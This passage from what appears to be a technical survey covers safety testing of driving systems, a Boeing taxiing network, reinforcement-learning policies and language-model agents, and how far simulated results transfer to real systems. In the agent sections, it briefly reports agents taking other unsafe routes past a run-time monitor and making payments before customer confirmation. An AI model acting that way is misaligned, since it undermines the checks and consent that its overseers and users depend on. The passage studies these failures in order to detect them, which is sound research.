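They also argue that deliberately difficult tests do not always make a car safer. Suppose a single fault causes failures with probability P in real driving, and engineers fix it as soon as a test reveals it. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is P(1 − P)ᵗ. If each difficult test reveals the fault with probability d, the expected failure probability is P(1 − d)ᵗ, so difficult tests are better only if d is larger than P. It usually is when the tester targets the situations in which the fault causes failures. But suppose the tester divides difficult tests equally among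 100 scenarios, and the fault affects only one of them, merging, which makes up 5% of driving. Random testing then covers merging five times as often.

O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the probability means little without an accurate model of traffic, but reply that their method still finds dangerous situations when the model is wrong. Importance sampling also lets the tester check how much an error in p would matter by recalculating the weights for the same 1,000 runs, without a new simulation. If the running pedestrian were three times as likely, the weighted failures would add up to 400 × 0.0075 + 100 × 0.001 = 3.1, or 0.0031 per run. This works for any p whose failures q already covers well.

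Better data can reduce the error. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select test cases from a very large study of natural driving, aiming to match real conditions and also include high-risk cases. Any recording may still miss the rarest dangers, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the profile changes as new roads and roadworks appear.

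For the truck, Warner and colleagues assumed an upper limit on sensor noise instead of measuring real noise. They set the typical error in the perceived distance along the road at 1 metre plus 2% of that distance. They expect the truck to be at least as safe as in the tests if its sensor stays within this limit. That is plausible, but it assumes that smaller errors never cause a failure that larger ones avoid, and several of the autopilots discussed earlier failed easier tests after passing harder ones. A failure rate calculated from such a limit also isn't the rate on real roads.

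Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the failure rate in simulation with the rate in a limited number of real tests. In their invented example, a near miss occurs in 17 of 500 real road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but calculate only 83%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and meets the requirement. With a further 50,000 simulations, they estimate that the simulated rate is between 2.7% and 3.0%, though the real rate could still differ from it by a percentage point or more.

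The check also works poorly when failures are rare. If crashes occur in 1 of 100,000 scenarios, 500 road tests will almost certainly contain none, so a simulator in which crashes never happen would pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using conservative Bayesian inference to add other evidence, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models. Before testing, an assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000. The assessor then calculates the least favourable result, given the test data, across all prior distributions that fit this belief. This can support a stronger claim than the tests alone would, but the assessor must justify the 90% with evidence from outside the tests.

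## Testing learned perception, learned policies and language-model agents

Nobody can write an inequality over pixel values that defines which images contain a pedestrian, which is why the car needs a trained network. Testers therefore state properties about things they can define, such as the required gap at the crossing, which can be written as an inequality, whether the car stops in time, or whether the network's output stays consistent from one moment to the next. Trained policies and language-model agents are also hard to specify, because no document lists the correct action for every situation.

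### Where a perception error would matter

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, too many to search directly. Many classification errors are also harmless because the car would still stop in time. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, therefore work out where an error would matter before they look at any images.

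Their main example is an automatic emergency brake that must keep the distance to a stationary vehicle above zero. Radar measures this distance up to 30 metres, and beyond that the car relies on a camera and an image classifier. The search works as follows:

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and use Breach to find the starting speeds and distances that satisfy the property.
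2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting conditions that pass with the perfect classifier and fail with the wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
4. Search that region for images that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Simulate the complete system with those images to see whether the error causes a collision.

If the car hits the vehicle even in step 1, better perception cannot prevent the collision. Either the braking logic is at fault, or the starting conditions leave too little room to stop.

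For step 4, the researchers described each picture with three numbers: the vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested the image classifier AlexNet on 1,000 pictures spread evenly over the ranges of these numbers and fitted an approximate map of its errors. AlexNet tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road. The table shows the results of moving the vehicle to one side without changing the car's starting speed or distance. The robustness is the smallest distance between the two vehicles, so a negative value means that the simulated car drove through the obstacle.

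| Starting speed and distance | Vehicle's position in the picture | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mph, 45 m | middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | middle of the road | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | left | 12.41 |

The score jumps because the classifier either detects the vehicle or misses it. A score of 9 alone gives an optimiser no indication that a different picture would lead to a crash, so it helps to search for classifier errors separately.

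Some classification errors were harmless. From an initial speed of 28 mph and a distance of 50 metres, the car stopped with almost 10 metres to spare despite a misclassified image. Another classifier, Inception-v3, made an isolated error on a vehicle less than 5 metres away, where the braking system uses radar instead of the camera.

The method needs grey-box access, because the tester has to replace the classifier and know when the car relies on it. It can also miss failures. A classifier that switches between right and wrong from frame to frame might cause a braking failure that neither a perfect nor an always-wrong classifier would, and step 3 would then discard the starting conditions that lead to it. Three numbers also describe only a small part of a camera image.

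### An aircraft that loses the centreline

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator with VerifAI (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). Boeing did not tell the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not target conditions known to be missing from those images.

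Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started up to 8 metres to one side, so the researchers gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get there:

F[0,10] G (offset ≤ 1.5)

Here G applies until the end of the 30-second run. A Scenic program varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. TaxiNet satisfied the property in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. Failures were so common that the researchers did not need a guided search to find them.

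They plotted the robustness against each condition to find the causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated for no obvious reason. The researchers then noticed the aircraft's own shadow moving across the image, and the fluctuations disappeared when they repeated the tests with shadows switched off in the simulator.

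When the controller used the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, every retested counterexample passed, so the network, not the controller, caused the failures.

The researchers then retrained the network on simulated images, using as many as Boeing had used for the original:

| Training images | Runs satisfying the property | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
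| Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes at the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The network retrained with the extra scenes kept the aircraft on the runway at the crossing, though the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. That network also did worse on the rest of the runway than the other retrained networks.

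Adding failures to the training data did not always help. When the researchers enlarged the random training set by 20% with more random scenes, 85% of runs passed, compared with 73% when they added only images of the crossing. An engineer who retrains a network on its counterexamples therefore has to rerun all the tests, including those the network used to pass.

The new training images came from the same Scenic program as the tests, or from close variants of it. The improvement shows that the network learned those conditions, but may not extend to another runway or to weather outside the program's ranges.

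### Objects that vanish between frames

Some perception errors break a rule that needs no definition of a pedestrian. If a detector reports a pedestrian in one video frame and the pedestrian is still in plain view in the next, the detector should report them again. With the operator X for "in the next frame", the property is

G((detected ∧ X visible) → X detected)

The simulator provides the pedestrian's position, so a monitor can determine whether the pedestrian is visible. Recorded road video doesn't include that position, but a tester can still flag a pedestrian whom the detector reports in the first and third frames but not in the second.

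This rule is both too strict and too weak. A single lost frame violates it, although most cars can cope with that, and a detector that never reports anybody passes by default. The requirement on the whole car suggests a better limit. With the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the car at the crossing had 4 metres to spare beyond the required gap, so at 10 metres per second it could afford to miss the pedestrian for 0.4 seconds. The property then becomes

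G((G[0,0.4] visible) → (F[0,0.4] detected))

Whenever the pedestrian stays in view for 0.4 seconds, the detector must report them at least once in that time. The limit applies only to that speed and distance, so a faster car would need a stricter one.

Many detectors also output a confidence between 0 and 1 and report an object if the confidence exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. If the monitor scores "detected" as the confidence minus 0.5, a window whose highest confidence is 0.53 has a robustness of 0.03. A search can then make the pedestrian harder to detect step by step, which the emergency brake's sudden jump from 9 to −24 did not allow. The monitor must match detections to individual pedestrians. Otherwise, detections of a second pedestrian nearby could hide the fact that the detector has lost the first.

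### Neuron coverage

A tester who can look inside a network may want to know how much of it the tests have used. Code coverage is little help, because a network runs almost the same lines of code for every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a measure based on the network's neurons, the small units that each compute one number. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

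neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

In the DeepXplore experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The researchers concluded that neuron coverage was a significantly better measure of thorough testing than code coverage. But a measure can easily be better than code coverage for neural networks and still be a poor guide to whether the tests find faults.

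Later experiments found weaknesses in neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites a study in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of the neurons, and its own experiments found new corner cases after coverage had reached 100%. The 25-input result probably differs from the result for the 10,000 digit images because the networks and thresholds were different. A tester can also raise the score by lowering the threshold t.

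Other researchers proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several, including k-multisection coverage, which divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range. Usman, Sun and colleagues built a tool that reports six such measures and applied it to networks including TaxiNet (*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, 2022).

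*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found little connection between coverage and a network's robustness, meaning its resistance to small changes in its input. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that tests generated to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects, looked less natural and made the network favour some answers over others.

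Neuron-level coverage is also hard to compute for large language models. *RACC* (2026) describes neuron-level criteria as impractical at that scale and instead measures coverage along a few directions in the model's internal state that correspond to safety concepts. Low neuron coverage can still show that a set of tests is too narrow, but the evidence doesn't support stopping testing because coverage is high.

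### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn a high reward, but a policy can do so and still violate a property. A delivery robot that arrives quickly in 999 runs and falls down the stairs in one can have a high average reward. The learned adversaries described earlier can test such a policy as a black box. Other methods use information about the task or the policy's training history.

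Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, first search for a way to complete the task without using the policy. In the video game Super Mario Bros., their search tries a sequence of actions and backtracks whenever the character dies, for example by falling into a pit. The states it backtracks to are called boundary states, because a wrong action there leads to failure. The researchers then start the policy near these states and check whether it avoids failure. They also randomly vary the successful run to produce many different runs, which take the policy into unfamiliar states where they can measure its performance.

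These tests depend on the game, not the policy, so testers can use the same set to compare several policies. However, the autopilot experiments on starting mid-manoeuvre showed that a system with memory may behave differently when a test places it in a state than when it gets there by itself.

Evolutionary search also works for learned policies. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing them, describes methods that use genetic algorithms and machine-learning models to steer the search towards faulty sequences of states and actions. STARLA, from *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), is of this type, and uses a learned model to estimate which runs are likely to contain a fault so that the search can concentrate on them. MDPFuzz, a tool from 2022, randomly changes the starting state and keeps a change if it lowers the policy's total reward or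 leads to an unfamiliar sequence of states. Low reward is a convenient guide, but it can lead the search towards slow or clumsy runs instead of dangerous ones.

A well-trained policy may fail so rarely that a search finds no failures to guide it. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in 2018 by learning from weaker versions of the same agent. Suppose an early version fails once in 100 runs and the final version once in 100,000. In 10,000 runs, the early version will fail about 100 times, while the final version will probably not fail at all. They trained a network on failures of the weaker versions to predict which starting conditions are dangerous, and used its predictions to choose tests for the final agent. They weighted the results, as in importance sampling, to obtain an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. In simulated driving and in controlling a simulated humanoid,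 the method took minutes to hours instead of days.

The method relies on the final agent failing in similar situations to its predecessors. If later training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor will score the tests that would reveal it as safe, and the method will rarely sample them. The tester may then get a failure rate that is low and looks precise, as can happen with a poorly chosen sampling distribution.

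### Rules about tool calls

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that search a database, cancel a booking or make a payment. Each run produces an ordered list of messages and tool calls, which a monitor can read like any other trace. The order of the calls usually matters more than their exact timing, so researchers mostly use linear temporal logic.

Take the rule that an agent must not make a payment before the customer has confirmed it:

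¬((¬confirmed) U pay)

The part inside the outer brackets describes a run in which a payment happens with no confirmation before it, and the first ¬ forbids such a run. An agent that looks up an order, gets a confirmation and then pays satisfies the formula. An agent that pays and then asks for confirmation violates it, even though the account balance is the same in both cases. An agent that never pays also satisfies the formula, so the tester needs a separate requirement that the agent complete legitimate payments.

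Under this formula, one confirmation permits every later payment. If the customer confirms 20 euros and the agent pays 20 and then 500, the monitor reports no violation. A stricter rule requires each payment to follow a confirmation of the same amount to the same recipient. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language that can compare such values across a trace.

They used it to test seven models on tasks with simple arithmetic tools. Every model did worst on ordering. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. A wrong order is harmless in arithmetic, but it would matter if one of the calls were an identity check.

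Checking only the final state can also miss violations. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents...* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a compromised script that creates an unauthorised folder, which a clean-up step removes before the task ends. The paper's monitor records the relevant parts of the computer's state after every step, and a model checker checks the recorded run against the formula. The result applies only to that run and doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave in others.

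### Generating tests for agents

In *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) generate tests from regulations on payments, health data and smart-home devices. A language model turns each regulation into formulas that either express the "not before" rule above or require one event to eventually lead to another. The researchers checked every formula and kept 73.9%. A program then builds a sequence of tool calls one step at a time and discards any step that breaks a formula, so the finished sequence is a correct solution.

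To turn this solution into a test, the program removes the safety steps and has a language model describe the rest as a request. For example, the solution "create a user, verify them, grant access" becomes the request "create a user and grant them access". The tested model receives the request, the tools and the full regulation, and has to add the missing safety steps itself. It passes only if it reaches the right final state without violating a formula.

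On the smart-home tasks, GPT-5 passed 75% of the tests when the request listed the steps and 28% when it gave only the goal. Newer models may do better. The two kinds of formula specify the order of calls but not their contents, so they cannot limit the size of a transfer. The generator produces tests systematically, but it never uses the tested model's earlier answers, so it lacks the feedback that guides falsification.

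Agents that talk to customers need tests with several turns. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a language model's general knowledge of the business. Each rule has a condition, a trigger and a required result. For example, if a reservation belongs to Bob and Alice asks to add a bag to it, the agent must not change the reservation. The program creates the reservation in a simulated airline database, has a language model play Alice, and checks the messages, tool calls and database changes.

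The program derived 551 rules from airline, retail and telephone-company agents. It found violations of 89 rules (about 16%) with one underlying model and 121 (about 22%) with another. Around 60% of the runs with a violation left no sign of it in the final state. Without strategies for varying the simulated customer's conversation, the number of violated rules found for the first model fell from 89 to 6. Some verdicts come from a language model. Some rules also come from its assumptions about the business, so an engineer has to confirm that the company wants them.

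A tester with access only to the chat window cannot see tool calls. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, hold exploratory conversations with the agent and build a graph of its activities, much as black-box checking learns a state machine. They then replay a conversation up to a critical step and change one message, such as answering "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. The tests covered an average of 39 to 46 distinct checkpoints per agent. A language model judges the outcome from the conversation alone, so the method checks no formal property and would miss a booking that the agent cancelled without saying so.

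When several agents work together, testers can also measure how many of their connections the tests exercise. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) defines four coverage criteria, one each for agents, permitted tool connections, restricted tool connections and delegations.

Much of the related research, including *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), applies rules while the agent is running. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour and found that run-time monitoring was the most mature way to enforce it. In one study they cite, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found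 other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies.

### No natural distance to a violation

Traces, monitors and counterexamples work for language-model agents much as they do for cars, but robustness mostly fails to guide the search. Whether a payment happens before confirmation is a yes-or-no property, so its score is as flat as the one for the car's gears. An agent that asks for confirmation immediately gets the same score as one that almost paid first, so the score gives the generator no basis for choosing which conversation to pursue.

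Elkoussy and Perez calculate a graded score from many rules at once:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

With three rules weighted 5, 3 and 2, a run that breaks only the rule weighted 2 scores 0.8. The score can be used as a training reward, and in experiments this improved both compliance and accuracy. It has a serious weakness for falsification, because every run without a violation scores 1, whether it was a near miss or a comfortable pass.

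Some rules do contain a number that a tester can approach gradually. *AdaT²* (2026) treats the conditions in an agent's policy as boundaries and places tests on and near them, a long-established technique in software testing. For example, one banking agent is allowed to change an account only after the customer correctly gives two of four personal details. A customer who gives one correct detail is just outside the boundary, and one who gives two is just inside. However, this only measures how close the request is to the limit. An agent may handle requests near the limit perfectly and still fail on a much simpler one when the customer tells a persuasive story.

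A tester who can read the model's output probabilities could use the probability of a premature payment call as a better guide. A conversation that raises this probability from 0.1% to 5% is closer to a violation, even if the agent still asks for confirmation. However, a chat window doesn't show these probabilities, and a few words can change them abruptly.

Language-model agents also often respond differently when a tester repeats the same conversation. If an agent pays too early in 5% of runs of a conversation, a single run will miss the fault 95% of the time. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs 59 passes in a row, and the result applies only to that conversation.

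## Whether simulated results hold for the real system

Nearly every pass and failure described so far happened in a simulator. Before relying on such a result, an engineer needs to know whether repeating the test in the same simulator gives the same result, whether another simulator gives it too, and whether the real system behaves the same way. A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, one that ignores rain may repeat every run exactly but be wrong about wet roads.

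### Running the same test again

Many driving simulators can produce different traces from the same test case, but the search methods described earlier mostly assume that the trace is always the same. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing about it has changed.

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, using a driving system whose randomness they could control. In 40 of the scenarios (31%), the number of violations varied between runs. In one of them, the tested car met another car at a four-way stop and, depending on the run, drove through safely, got stuck or caused a collision. In the simpler simulator MetaDrive, with a different driving system, each of the 200 scenarios gave the same result every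 time.

The 31% probably overstates how often the verdict changed, because a scenario with one violation in some runs and two in others also counted as varying. Some of the variation also came from recording errors. In one scenario, a bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA reported between zero and five collisions.

Osikowicz and colleagues suggest several reasons why repeated runs of the same simulation can give different results. A simulator does many calculations in parallel, and they can finish in a different order each time. Because computers round decimal numbers, adding them in a different order can change the last digit. A tiny difference in position may then decide which car enters a junction first. Some programs also schedule events by the computer's clock instead of simulated time, so the result depends on the machine's speed.

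*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) examined five combinations of simulator and driving system, using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. The share of tests whose verdict changed between runs ranged from 1% to 74%. Some testers discard such tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), for example, discarded the 1% to 5% that it found. This can remove the tests that matter, because small differences between runs are most likely to change the verdict when the car is close to a violation.

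Flakiness also makes a search less reliable, because a single run can miss a failure. Amini and colleagues compared two versions of random testing, one that ran each test once and one that repeated each test and kept the worst score. The second found 12 to 888 more failures but needed more simulation per test. To reduce the amount of simulation, they trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run, with F1 scores of 82% to 96% in three of the set-ups. Flakiness causes a further problem for Monte Carlo tree search, which relies on exact replay. If a replay takes a different course, the search continues from the wrong state.

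Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, this takes 25 hours.

### Comparing simulators

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives the example of a road with three curves on which the same lane-keeping software stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. An engineer who used only one of these simulators could not tell that the result depended on the simulator.

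The MultiSim method runs every test in two simulators during the search. The optimiser looks for tests that score badly in both, with a small difference between the scores. The researchers call a failure valid if it also occurs in the other simulators. Across three lane-keeping systems, an average of 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% when the search used one simulator.

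An earlier method, from *Two is Better Than One* (2023), searches separately in two simulators and then combines the results, prioritizing failures on which they agree. In Sorokin and colleagues' experiments, 65% of the failures it found were valid, so most of the improvement came from adding a second simulator rather than from how MultiSim combines the two. Running both during the search takes more computation, but MultiSim can reduce this by using a surrogate model to predict when the simulators will disagree and skipping those tests.

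"Valid" here means only that the simulators agree. They may all leave out the same thing, such as glare from a low sun, and then agree on a wrong result. Prioritizing agreement can also hide a real fault that appears only in the more realistic simulator. The method is therefore better at removing false alarms than at finding failures that simulation misses.

### A pedestrian crossing on a test track

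The most direct evidence about formal properties comes from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2020 experiment by Daniel Fremont and colleagues. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and used it to test a car running Apollo. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The property was

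G (distance > 2.5)

with the distance in metres between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a violation at the front is at least a very near miss. At the side there is more room.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests violated the property. The researchers chose seven tests for the track, including two that failed in simulation, three that passed with parameters close to those of failing tests, and two that passed and were surrounded by other passing tests. They ran these 23 times with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform.

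| Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Violation | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Pass, close to failing tests | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Pass, close to failing tests | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
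| Pass, close to failing tests | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Pass, surrounded by passes | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Pass, surrounded by passes | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The simulated violations recurred in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. The simulated passes held in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). Simulation was useful for choosing track tests, since picking at random from the 1,294 simulated tests would mostly have selected passes. Choosing well mattered because setting up the track took eight people half a day and each run took another 10 to 15 minutes.

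The percentages are very uncertain. If the runs were independent, 5 out of 8 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 24% and 91%, but all eight runs came from just two test cases. Passes were also so much more common than violations in simulation that the simulator could miss more failures than it correctly predicts, even if few of the passes are wrong. If 62.5% of the roughly 26 simulated violations were real, the simulator would have correctly predicted about 16 failures. If only 2% of the other 1,268 tests would fail on the track, it would have missed about 25. The five runs of the safest tests cannot rule out a rate of 2%.

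Only one test passed in simulation but failed on the track, and it had the second-largest margin of the seven tests. The warning sign was that tests with similar parameters failed. A single run can't establish a rule, but it suggests that testers should consider the results of similar tests as well as a passing test's robustness.

### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Some of the disagreement came from the track equipment. The dummy's platform could not start automatically at a set time, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Satellite positioning errors could also change the car's starting position. Other differences arose because the simulator produced a sparser cloud of laser measurements and Apollo ran on a different computer. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator misrepresented a slight uphill slope.

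To separate the effects of the equipment from those of the simulator, the researchers simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the pedestrian's actual timing from the track. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest deviation between two traces in position (metres) or timing (seconds). The distance ranged from 5.1 to 10.9 between the track and the simulator, and from 1.1 to 3.7 between simulations that should have been identical. Since the simulator was deterministic, the variation between simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

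Engineers could transfer a temporal-logic guarantee from the simulator to the real car if they had a small enough upper bound on the Skorokhod distance. The largest margin in the seven chosen tests was 3.45 metres, so deviations of 5 or more are too large to transfer the guarantee. The simulator could suggest good track tests, but passing in simulation could not guarantee passing on the track.

The track runs also differed from one another, so even a perfect simulator could not have matched all of them. In one test, the car's closest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. A simulator that always produces the same result makes faults easier to reproduce, but it shows only one of the possible real outcomes. A better comparison would check whether simulated and real runs vary by similar amounts.

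The researchers also looked for the causes of the six violations on the track. Four came from planning, as Apollo switched between giving way and going first. One came from a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. In the run with the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A simulated run and a track run can violate the same property for different reasons, so an engineer who fixes a fault seen in the simulator should check that the same fault occurs on the track.

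### Small cars in two worlds

Small model cars allow many more physical tests. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale car with a simulated copy on an 11-metre track. They disturbed the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and noise, or with adversarial patterns designed to make the car steer the wrong way. Three lane-keeping networks drove 642 laps, half of them in simulation.

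The researchers scored each lap by how badly and how early the car left the track. The real and simulated cars' scores matched for 58% of the 285 combinations of network and image effect. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. Under the adversarial patterns, the scores matched in 56% of 36 combinations, and the simulated car did worse in the rest. Real images vary more than simulated ones, which probably makes a fixed pattern less effective.

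Comparing only overall success rates would have hidden much of this disagreement. With the image effects, the car completed 31% of simulated laps and 28% of real ones without leaving the track. Yet of 86 simulated passes that Stocco and colleagues examined further, 25 failed on the real track. The check that Zhao and colleagues propose compares failure rates, so a simulator could pass it while giving the wrong result on many individual tests. That may be acceptable for estimating a failure probability, but engineers need correct individual results to find and fix faults.

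Simulation could still help choose which of those 86 passes to repeat on the real track. Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain the network was in simulation and considered repeating only the more uncertain half. This would have saved about 13 hours and found 21 of the 25 failures, but the four it missed were among the 21 severe ones.

Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulated and real cars, which weakens the comparison because some differences may come from the networks. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco avoided this problem in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) by using the same software throughout. They tested a network that steers from camera images and a system of separate modules that detects obstacles with a laser-like depth sensor. Between full simulation and reality, they added two steps. In one,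 a real car drove but received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added.

The table shows the number of failed runs.

| System and setting | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Separate modules, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
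| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Full simulation wrongly made the camera network look unsafe among the difficult obstacles and safe in the unfamiliar room, where the real car failed every time. The number of runs is small, but the results suggest that perception was the main cause. The simulated car turned left much more tightly than the real one. Using a real car removed this error, but the camera network still failed every run among the difficult obstacles when it received simulated images. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality.

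This evidence supports using different test setups for different purposes. A simulator may be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all three settings, but it requires a physical car driving in real time, so it would be impractical for a search that needs thousands of runs.

### Simulators built from learned world models

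A conventional simulator follows rules that programmers wrote for movement, light and traffic. The newer simulators mentioned earlier use a world model to generate the surroundings in response to the tested car. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next, often by generating camera images. These images may resemble real ones more closely than hand-built graphics do, which could reduce the perception problem.

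It makes all three comparisons harder. According to Cui and colleagues, a scenario in a world model is a family of possible runs, specified by a map, a route, a starting state, weather, the behaviour of other road users, a text prompt and a random seed. If an engineer changes the driving software, the surroundings may also develop differently from the same starting point. A pass after a repair might mean either that the fault is gone or that the dangerous situation never occurred.

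Two world models may also give matching results because they learned from similar recordings. If those recordings contain few cyclists at night, both models may generate unrealistic ones. When a generated pedestrian moves strangely, the engineer has no line of code to check or correct.

Formal properties are harder to check in some video-based world models. A monitor needs the distance between the car and the pedestrian, which a conventional simulator can calculate from their stored positions. These world models provide only images and estimates of the road users' paths. An error of half a metre in the estimate could make the monitor report the near miss at the crossing as a violation, or a violation as a near miss.

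Cui and colleagues' measurements from August 2026 cover an earlier step, whether the simulator produces the requested test at all. They used DriveArena, a simulator whose images come from a world model, with two driving networks and six kinds of prompt. DriveArena had the 84% success rate mentioned earlier, and on other routes it produced complete evidence for 74 of 80 requests (92.5%). These rates do not show whether a real car would have behaved the same way. Showing that would take a comparison like the one at GoMentum Station. Cui and colleagues note that researchers usually judge such world models by qualities like visual realism, consistency over time and plausible movement. A world model can do well on all of these and still produce misleading test results.

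### What practitioners report

Song, Gao and colleagues (July 2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems for *In the Driver's Seat*. The interviewees came from nine companies in six countries, and seven of the companies were large. The researchers recruited seven of the interviewees through existing contacts. The sample is too small to show how common a practice is, but it shows which problems remain in companies with far more resources than most academic groups.

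The practitioners doubted that their scenarios covered enough rare situations. They add scenarios from road data and generators, but one practitioner warned that those produced by optimisation or AI can be unrealistic. None described an established method for deciding when coverage or realism is sufficient.

They judged a simulator's fidelity by its purpose, much as the small-car experiments suggest. Lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour were especially hard to reproduce. Some described newer techniques that rebuild real places as three-dimensional scenes, but said materials, reflections and objects that change shape are still difficult to reproduce.

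One practitioner also said that engineers often have to convert and compress a neural network to fit it on a vehicle's computer, and that it may then behave differently. Better graphics cannot fix this, because the simulator is running a different version of the network from the vehicle. Testing the compressed version, on the vehicle's own hardware if possible, would remove much of this difference.

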